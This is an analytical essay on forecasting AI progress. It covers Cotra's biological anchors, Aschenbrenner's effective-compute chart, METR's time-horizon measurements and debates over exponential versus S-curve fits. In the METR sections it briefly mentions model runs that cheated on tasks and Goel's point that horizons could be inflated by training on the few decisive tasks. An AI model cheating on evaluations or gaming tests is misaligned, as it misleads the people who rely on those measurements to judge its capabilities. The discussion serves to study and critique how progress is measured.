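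The problem was Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which works out at about 1.3x a year, while Epoch AI estimates 3x. The gap compounds to a factor of 65 in five years and eleven orders of magnitude in thirty. Cotra had written, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of six image-recognition models, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because she thought progress would be harder on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark. Later research found that the measured rate varies by an order of magnitude between tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and the research found faster progress on hard ones, where there is more left to improve.

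Effective compute combines the two trends. According to Alexander, Cotra's model and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson projected that it would grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. The table extends both rates from GPT-3 in May 2020 to the anchors.

| Anchor (FLOP, with 2020 algorithms) | Crossed at 3.6x a year | Crossed at 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 2032 | 2026 |
| 10^33 | 2037 | 2029 |
| 10^36 | 2042 | 2032 |
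| 10^41 | 2051 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates are later than the middle column suggests, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. The comparison still shows how much the slope matters. Correcting the slope moves the 10^33 crossing by eight years, while changing the requirement a thousandfold moves the crossing by three years at the faster rate. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

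Alexander concludes that Cotra's approach was sound and that one parameter made the forecast wrong. He notes that progress has come from scaling, as Cotra expected, and not from the new paradigm that Yudkowsky thought would make the calculation irrelevant. The evidence supports him on the supply of compute but is much less informative about the anchors. He points out that 2030 fits current opinion, but that opinion is also a forecast. At the table's faster rate, effective compute passed the short-horizon anchor in about September 2026 without anything happening on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This is weak evidence against the anchor, because an error of one order of magnitude moves the crossing by a year.

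Yudkowsky also deserves some credit. His complaint about 2006 methods concerned the parameter that turned out to be wrong, and he correctly predicted the direction of the error. The blogger Nostalgebraist, who thought the model mostly restated an assumption about Moore's Law, did not say which way the algorithmic forecast would err, but warned in passing that it rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data. He also objected that the model treated such rates as single fixed numbers. If Cotra had given them wide ranges, her forecast would have put more probability on early dates. Her actual forecast gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median.

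### Aschenbrenner's school grades

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the best-known recent chart of this kind in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. The vertical axis shows effective compute on a log scale. Labels beside it match GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. The trend reaches a higher label, an automated AI researcher or engineer, around 2027. Aschenbrenner wrote that believing this forecast requires only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

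Aschenbrenner counted orders of magnitude instead of using the brain to place his top line. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, he estimated 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude from compute and 1 to 2 from algorithms, or 4.5 to 6 in all. For the four years after GPT-4, to the end of 2027, he expected 2 to 3 from compute and 1 to 3 from algorithms, for a total of 3 to 6 and a best guess of about 5. He added gains from what he called "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or time to reason. He argued that since about five orders of magnitude had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a high-school student, another five should produce a jump of similar size.

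This argument's strength is that the earlier jumps really happened. GPT-2 struggled to keep a story coherent, while GPT-4 did well on exams written for good students. Anyone who predicted in 2019 that further scaling would bring little would have been wrong. Aschenbrenner's argument also doesn't depend on a theory of how brains compute, so the 20-watt objection doesn't apply to it.

But the axis measures an input, and Aschenbrenner placed the school grades beside it by judgement after seeing what each model could do. Three such points cannot show that the distance from preschooler to high-school student equals the distance from high-school student to researcher. At his best-guess rate of 1.25 orders of magnitude a year, the date moves back by 1.6 years if the second step takes seven orders instead of five, and by four years if it takes ten. The comparison with pupils also hides how uneven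 the models are, since GPT-4 knew far more facts than any teenager but failed at puzzles that most teenagers can do.

The wording of a line's label can matter even more than the line's height. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, cites a survey of AI researchers about two similar-sounding milestones. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

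Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude is also uncertain. His range for algorithmic progress is wide, and the Hernandez and Brown rate would give only 0.9 orders of magnitude in four years, just below the bottom of that range. Epoch AI's rate of 3x a year gives 1.9, close to his best guess of two. Nobody can observe effective compute directly, because it depends on how much extra compute older methods would have needed to match a new model, and that varies with the task. If the step to an automated researcher is exactly five orders of magnitude, his overall range of three to six in four years puts it anywhere from mid-2026 to late 2029.

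Data could also run short. Under the rule that Hoffmann and colleagues found, two to three orders of magnitude more compute requires ten to thirty times as much text, and developers had already used much of the good text on the internet. Aschenbrenner acknowledged this and said it widened his error bars. He expected laboratories to get round the shortage with synthetic data and training methods that let models learn more from each example.

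### What had come true by late 2026

Aschenbrenner's straight line for compute held at least until mid-2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier. That is an increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 0.6 a year, slightly faster than the 0.5 a year Aschenbrenner had assumed. If Epoch AI's figure for algorithms is right too, effective compute has grown by about one order of magnitude a year. At that rate, it would grow by nearly five orders of magnitude between GPT-4's release and the end of 2027.

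Models have also become much more capable, as the ARC-AGI-1 results show. Alexander adds that, by early 2026, models in METR's tests were working through tasks that take people hours. These gains fit Aschenbrenner's expectation of another visible jump and are evidence against the view that scaling had stopped improving models.

They are poor evidence for the chart, however. Much of the progress on such tests came from reasoning models, which Alexander treats as a break in the trend around 2024, on a variable that Cotra had not measured. Aschenbrenner had foreseen such gains but counted them separately from his orders of magnitude. A forecaster therefore cannot divide the improvement since GPT-4 by the growth in effective compute to work out how far away a given label is. Garfinkel's argument about OpenAI's 2018 chart also applies, since faster growth in the input means that each order of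 magnitude produced less progress.

Whether the top label is right will depend on how well AI systems do the work itself. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that long timelines need rethinking: AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either could come well before or well after effective compute reaches five orders of magnitude above GPT-4's.

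## METR's time-horizon chart: how each point is made

Aschenbrenner used his own judgement to match each model to a school grade. METR's researchers measure ability in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. They give people and AI models the same tasks, then estimate the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this length as the model's time horizon.

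METR plots the horizons against release dates on a chart with a logarithmic y-axis. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. These times describe the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the models run. The models usually finish several times faster than people do.

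A time horizon is a statistical estimate, as the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. It depends on the tasks, the people who were timed and the curve METR fits, whereas someone could in principle count compute.

### Tasks and human times

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are very short software tasks, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems where the aim is to optimise something. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person one second, and the longest takes between 20 and 30 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

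To find out how long a task takes, METR pays people to do it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours.

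Nguyen and Fithian report that a task typically gets about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. Human times are scarcest for the long tasks that matter most for new models. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five (METR, 2026).

The lengths are also noisy. In a research note for METR in March 2026, Barry compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and found that 80% of individual times were within a factor of about three of the task's "true" length. For estimates made without timing, 80% were within a factor of four. A task that an expert estimates at eight hours could easily be a three-hour task or a twenty-hour one.

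### From passes and failures to a horizon

The model attempts each task several times (typically eight, according to Barry's note, though METR's website gives six), and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time a person needs. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. METR fits h and β separately for each model, so that the curve matches the observed passes and failures as closely as possible. METR gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar problems.

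The formula is easier to read as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For the 80% horizon, the odds must be 4 to 1, which gives

80% horizon = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has an h of 8 hours and a β of 0.5. Then 1/β is 2, and (1/4)² is 1/16, so the 80% horizon is 8 hours divided by 16, or 30 minutes. A second model with the same h and a β of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 2 hours. The table gives the predicted success rates for both invented models.

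| Human time | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 67% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 128 hours | 20% | 6% |

The two models have the same point on METR's main chart, although the second is far more reliable on short tasks. The last two rows cover task lengths beyond any in the suite, so the formula's predictions for them can't be checked against data.

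A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others. In METR's example, GPT-5 attempted tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How far the choices move a point

Barry wrote the March 2026 note after METR found a mistake in its fitting program. The program used regularisation to penalise large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

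Barry then tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same attempts. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive model because its horizon was the closest to the end of the suite. (The figures marked "about" follow from percentage changes in the note.)

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Published method, after the fix | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 h | over 2 h |
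| Same slope β for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks only, with noise correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

In the second row, the model's horizon shortens by three hours even though its record improves. This happens because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Models occasionally fail such tasks, and the fitting program assigns a large penalty to each failure. It can reduce these penalties only by flattening the whole curve, and with no tasks above 30 hours to constrain the far end, the 50% crossing moves to the right. Across the alternative curves that Barry considered reasonable, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35%, and the 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

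Noise in the task lengths also inflates the horizons of the best models. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too long by chance. To estimate the effect, Barry added noise to the data, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to data without noise. This suggested that correcting for the noise might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but he could not rule out a reduction as small as 0% or as large as 60%. A simpler check, which capped all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

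The private-task figure depends on even less data. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it cut the published horizon by 40%, or nearly five hours, almost entirely because of four RE-Bench tasks out of the 228 tasks in total. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts at these four, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thought the scores were probably legitimate because the model was also good at other optimisation problems.

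All these values lie inside METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. METR computes the intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts, so they mainly reflect luck in which tasks the suite contains. Barry considers this the largest source of uncertainty. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as writing that METR "really mean[s] it" when it calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

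### Beyond sixteen hours

When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The suite has too few tasks that the newest models fail, and estimating a horizon requires failures as well as successes.

METR's reviewers also look for runs in which a model cheated, and rescore them where necessary. Counting these runs as failures gives a shorter horizon than counting them as successes, and the choice probably matters most for models that fail few tasks.

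METR released new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models did worse on work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

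### Unrealistic tasks and unrepresentative people

The most sweeping criticism is Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which argues that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. Much of his argument that the tasks are contrived comes from METR's own paper, which lists systematic differences between its tasks and real work. A program must be able to score each result, which leaves less room for judgement. No task involves working with or competing against others, few require economy with a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes.

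METR concedes most of this. Its website describes the tasks as much "cleaner" than real work. It also reports that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. METR therefore says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. It replies that its human testers are experienced professionals, but agrees that their times are probably too long because they lack the background an employee would have. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelance contractor.

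Witkin is right about what the horizon does not measure, and there is now some evidence of the size of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 coding agents completed, without help, 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts the 50% horizon on this work at a little over two hours, while METR's figure for Opus 4.6, a model from eight months earlier, was twelve hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks, the models and the way of judging success all differ, but it still makes it hard to treat METR's hours as hours of ordinary research work.

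The chart does measure something about AI capability. A model that can finish long, well-specified programming tasks is more useful than one that cannot, and Nguyen and Fithian find that how long METR's tasks take humans is, overall, a good predictor of how hard they are for AI.

### Fourteen tasks in the decisive range

Shashwat Goel's essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks had lengths in the range that determined the leading models' horizons at the time. A company could therefore raise its models' horizons, perhaps unintentionally, by training on the skills those few tasks require. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* repeated the criticism but wrongly implied that the whole test had only 14 samples. The suite then had 170 tasks.

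Time Horizon 1.1 partly meets the objection. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. For Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Keeping most tasks private also prevents models from memorising the answers, but developers can still train them on similar problems, a concern Chollet and colleagues raised about ARC-AGI. The jump on four RE-Bench tasks confirms that a few results can still greatly change a leading model's estimated time horizon.

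### Which success rate to use

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. The choice of success rate greatly changes the measured horizon. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the older suite but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as that of earlier models.

METR publishes 80% horizons. It replies that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Since the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, it expects the trend at higher rates to be similar too. This is a fair answer if the question is how fast the horizon is growing, but it doesn't show which tasks a model can do reliably today.

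The published figures for the newest models also fit the reply less well. With the average slope in METR's 2025 data, the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon, but for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 it is more than ten times. If that ratio has really doubled, reliability has been improving more slowly than the headline trend. But the increase may be an artefact, because a curve that is too flat raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When Barry gave all models the same slope, the ratio for Opus 4.6 fell to about five.

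This also bears on whether the published 80% horizons are too high, which is disputed. Barry argues that they are more likely to be too low, because most of the alternative curves raised them, as did the correction for noise. The main evidence that they are too high is that most recent models have shorter 80% horizons on the private tasks. Kwa, who led the original paper, had also considered a monotone spline, a flexible curve that can fall faster at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian report that when Barry fitted one for each model, it predicted results on unseen tasks no better than a logistic curve with the same slope for every model. That common-slope curve did best in Barry's comparison, which is a good reason to prefer its 80% horizon for Opus 4.6, about 1 hour 35 minutes, to the published 1 hour 10 minutes.

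The opposite complaint about fixed success rates is that they understate progress relative to people. Experts fail too, and more often on long tasks. If experts finished only 60% of the eight-hour tasks, a model that finished 50% would nearly match them, yet its horizon would be the same as if experts never failed. Even a model exactly as good as the experts at every task length would have a finite horizon, the length at which the experts' own success rate fell to 50%.

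METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths, which is one of the problems Barry says he could not address. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. An increase of that size would offset much of the downward correction for noise.

### Other kinds of work

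METR has also estimated horizons on benchmarks in other domains. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a claim such as "AI can now do twelve-hour tasks" is incomplete unless it names the kind of task.

These estimates need stronger assumptions than the main chart. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains that most benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both h and β. For those benchmarks, METR assumes the average slope from its own tasks, at which the odds of failure rise about 1.8-fold each time the task length doubles. Where results for individual tasks or groups of tasks are available, it estimates the slope. If the odds of failure rise less than 1.28-fold per doubling for more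 than half of the models, it leaves the benchmark out of the main analysis, because human time then predicts difficulty too weakly for a horizon to mean much.

That rule is sensible, but it leaves only domains in which longer tasks are clearly harder for AI. The similar trends across those domains are therefore not evidence about work where length and difficulty are only loosely related.

### Which errors change the growth rate

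For a forecast, the size of an error matters less than whether it changes every point on the line by the same factor. If slow testers made every task length twice what it should be, correcting this would halve all the horizons but leave the doubling time unchanged. The line would then reach any given horizon one doubling time later, or about four months at the recent pace. If METR's testers lack context to the same degree on short and long tasks, their slowness has only this effect.

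The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length. Suppose the true length of a task is t^1.1, where t is the recorded length in minutes. The recorded length is then correct for a one-minute task, but a task recorded at 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) really takes about 2,000. Correcting the lengths would stretch every vertical distance on the chart by 10% and raise the growth rate by the same percentage. The effect on the trend is modest, even though the error reaches a factor of two, because the chart spans so many doublings.

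The LessWrong reanalysis is consistent with this reasoning. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias without more data from METR. If more skilled people worked on the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than the other testers would have needed, and the true growth is faster than the chart shows. Barry argues that the lengths of the longest tasks are probably inflated, which would make the true growth slower than the chart shows.

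Changing the tasks has already changed the trend's slope once. When METR switched to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, although the models themselves had not changed. Lowering the older points and raising the newer ones shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new suite an improvement and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

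Nguyen and Fithian identify another distortion, which affects only part of the line. They allowed the relation between human time and difficulty for AI to follow a flexible curve shared by all models, and their model predicted unseen results better than METR's. Difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but elsewhere it rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of the easy stretch from March 2023, with GPT-4, to December 2024, with o1. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons grew exponentially, but their result means that equal steps on the chart do not represent equal gains in ability. Part of the growth in those years therefore reflects the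 choice of human time as the unit.

It is less clear whether the gap between METR's tasks and real work is constant. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap is widening, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict. In March, the OpenAI success rates quoted above were 23% and 13%. Putting the March and October figures into METR's formula, with each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two groups of tasks are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizons are well outside the range of task lengths in those groups. But the calculation suggests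 that Naam's conclusion depends on the choice of an 80% success rate, because at 50% the growth on real work was not much slower than on METR's chart.

An error in one point changes the slope most over short periods. The horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 6 hours, well within the uncertainty, the doubling time would be 5.4 months. From GPT-5's 3 hours in August 2025 to Opus 4.6's 12 hours is two doublings in six months, and the same correction would leave only one, halving the growth rate. Lee concludes that nobody can tell from these points whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

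## Several curves through METR's points: exponential, S-curve or faster

Even if every point on METR's chart were exact, a forecaster would still have to decide which points to use and what kind of curve to draw through them. The simplest choice is where to start the line. METR's January 2026 table gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon, which differ only in the first year of data used to calculate them.

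### Three start dates

The table below extends each line from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to 167 hours, which is about a month of full-time work. That is a 14-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings.

| Data from | Doubling time | Growth per year | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6× | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9× | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17× | January 2027 |

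The first and last dates are thirteen months apart. An error in the starting point matters less than the choice of line. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 6 hours, each date would be one doubling time later, which is three months on the fastest line and six and a half on the slowest.

All three lines rest on imperfect data. The longest combines results from two versions of the test, because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks. The two shorter lines use only the new version but have few points, as METR counts only 11 state-of-the-art models on it. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the doubling time since 2024.

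A short trend line also depends heavily on its first points. On the same tasks, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with METR's old evaluation software and 6.0 minutes with the new. Opus 4.5, eighteen months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled every 109 days if the line starts at 9.2 minutes, and every 98 days if it starts at 6.0.

The January table predates METR's March correction (METR, 2026), which lowered recent horizons more than older ones. By itself, this would make growth look slightly slower. Newer models seem to have offset this change, since Dror Poleg, who tracks METR's results file, reports doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, with data up to April 2026.

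### Whether the trend broke in 2024

Anyone who starts a new trend line at the steepest stretch of a finished chart will get a steep line, so a fair test has to account for the freedom to choose the starting point. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems judge research experiments, shows one way to do this for a different measure of progress. It tries a break in the trend at every model's release date that leaves at least three models on each side, and keeps the date that most improves the fit. It then resamples the data 1,000 times and chooses the date again each time, so that its error ranges include the uncertainty about when the break happened. METR's table, by contrast, just measures the trend from 2023 or 2024 onward.

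The better evidence for a break is that the faster trend did well on data that nobody had when it was proposed. METR's original paper of March 2025 noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that this estimate used only six data points. But in a later note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) puts the increase over the nine months after the paper at about sixfold. A doubling every seven months would have produced a 2.4-fold increase, and a doubling every four months a 4.8-fold one.

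Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Leading models were crossing this stretch in 2023 and 2024, but it probably explains little of the break in METR's published points. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and METR's published horizons match those estimates almost perfectly on a log scale (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's method appears to smooth over the flat stretch because it assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

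Growth also stayed fast after the flat stretch. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling every 97 days on average. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 6 hours, the doubling time would be 134 days, still well below 196.5.

Other data show a break at about the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines the results of many tests into one scale, finds that progress sped up 1.95-fold in April 2024, just under the twofold threshold it had set for detecting an acceleration. The drop in METR's doubling time from seven months to four is a 1.75-fold speedup.

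Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On METR's horizons and two other measures, a pair of straight lines (for METR, on a log scale) predicted best, with one line for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep. On this reading, the break near 2024 is the point where reasoning models overtook the others. However, several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

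The faster growth looks real, then, but it's unclear when it began. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out fifteen months later and was obviously better. With intervals that wide, readers can't use the chart to date a change of pace to within a few months.

Even if the break is real, the new pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward, which produced the reasoning models) accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. While that share was small, developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total budgets.

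### An S-curve with its inflection in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the growth had already begun to level off. They took METR's horizons for fifteen leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling and σ is the function METR uses to turn a number into a probability. METR had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated from their fit that the inflection point was on 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint.

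They also proposed a reason for the levelling off. Their second model multiplies two abilities, one of the base model and one added by training it to reason:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

Both b and r are S-curves, and r applies only to reasoning models. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, larger models and more data produced exponential growth until the cost became prohibitive, then reasoning kept the total rising. Without another breakthrough of similar size, progress should level off. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens afterwards.

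Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing until the last one passes its inflection point. This explains how a series of technologies, each with its own ceiling, can look like a single exponential. But in the simplified version they analyse, all the components grow from the beginning, so the percentage growth rate can only fall as they level off one after another. METR's horizons grew faster after 2024, which the fitted model can reproduce only because its reasoning term switches on when the first reasoning model arrives.

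*Think Fast* (2026) provides some independent evidence on the base curve. It measured horizons for models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. These horizons now exceed three minutes and have doubled about every 373 days, roughly half the pace of ordinary horizons. The slower pace supports treating reasoning as a separate source of growth. There is little support for the idea that base ability had begun to level off by the end of 2024, since Opus 4.6, from 2026, is among the record-setters. However, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 167 to 691 days, so a good deal of slowing could have gone undetected.

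Ge and colleagues then compared the errors of five curves. The errors they report must be in square minutes, so the last column shows their square roots, which give a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
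| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve has by far the lowest error in the table, but it is also the only model fitted to minimise that error. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to the passes and failures on individual tasks. This difference explains the result in the last row. The model there becomes a simple exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it is flexible enough to match METR's curve, yet its error is eight times larger.

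Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair for this reason. They add that their two-part models have more parameters than METR's, and that every error in the table was measured on the same data used to fit the curves. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show that existing forecasts are fragile.

### Minutes or logarithms

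Measuring errors in minutes does more than favour one row of the table. It also lets the newest models determine the curve. Suppose a curve puts GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 10% too high and GPT-4 ten times too low, using the horizons from METR's original suite:

| Model | Actual | Predicted | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 min | 190 min | 299 | 0.002 |
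| GPT-4 | 5.4 min | 0.54 min | 24 | 1 |

When errors are measured in minutes, the small miss on the new model counts nearly thirteen times as much as the large miss on GPT-4, but when they are measured in logarithms, the GPT-4 miss counts almost 600 times as much as the other. GPT-3.5, with a horizon of about 30 seconds, has almost no influence on a curve fitted in minutes. The S-curve therefore mainly describes the models since o1-preview in September 2024, whose horizons in minutes happened to rise in a fairly straight line.

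METR's uncertainty is proportional to the horizon. Its intervals run from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and from 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, about a factor of two in either direction for both. Fitting a curve to the logarithms of the horizons therefore correctly treats the two measurements as equally reliable, though a forecaster might reasonably want to give recent models more weight. A curve that typically passes within five minutes of the points is probably following noise, because the interval for the latest one is more than five hours wide.

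### What the next models did

The fitted S-curve has its inflection point in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of about 100 minutes. The fit therefore implies a ceiling of about twice that, or a little over three hours. Sandberg and colleagues warned about this error in S-curves fitted to noisy data.

METR's chart already included a model above that ceiling, Opus 4.5, which the January table puts at 289 minutes on the original suite. The preprint's fifteen models stop with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out a few days before Opus 4.5. One point with an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes could not have settled the question. Opus 4.6 nearly settled it, because its published horizon of 12 hours is more than three times the ceiling, and even the lowest of Barry's alternative estimates, 5 hours 20 minutes, is well above it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the preprint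 first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame".

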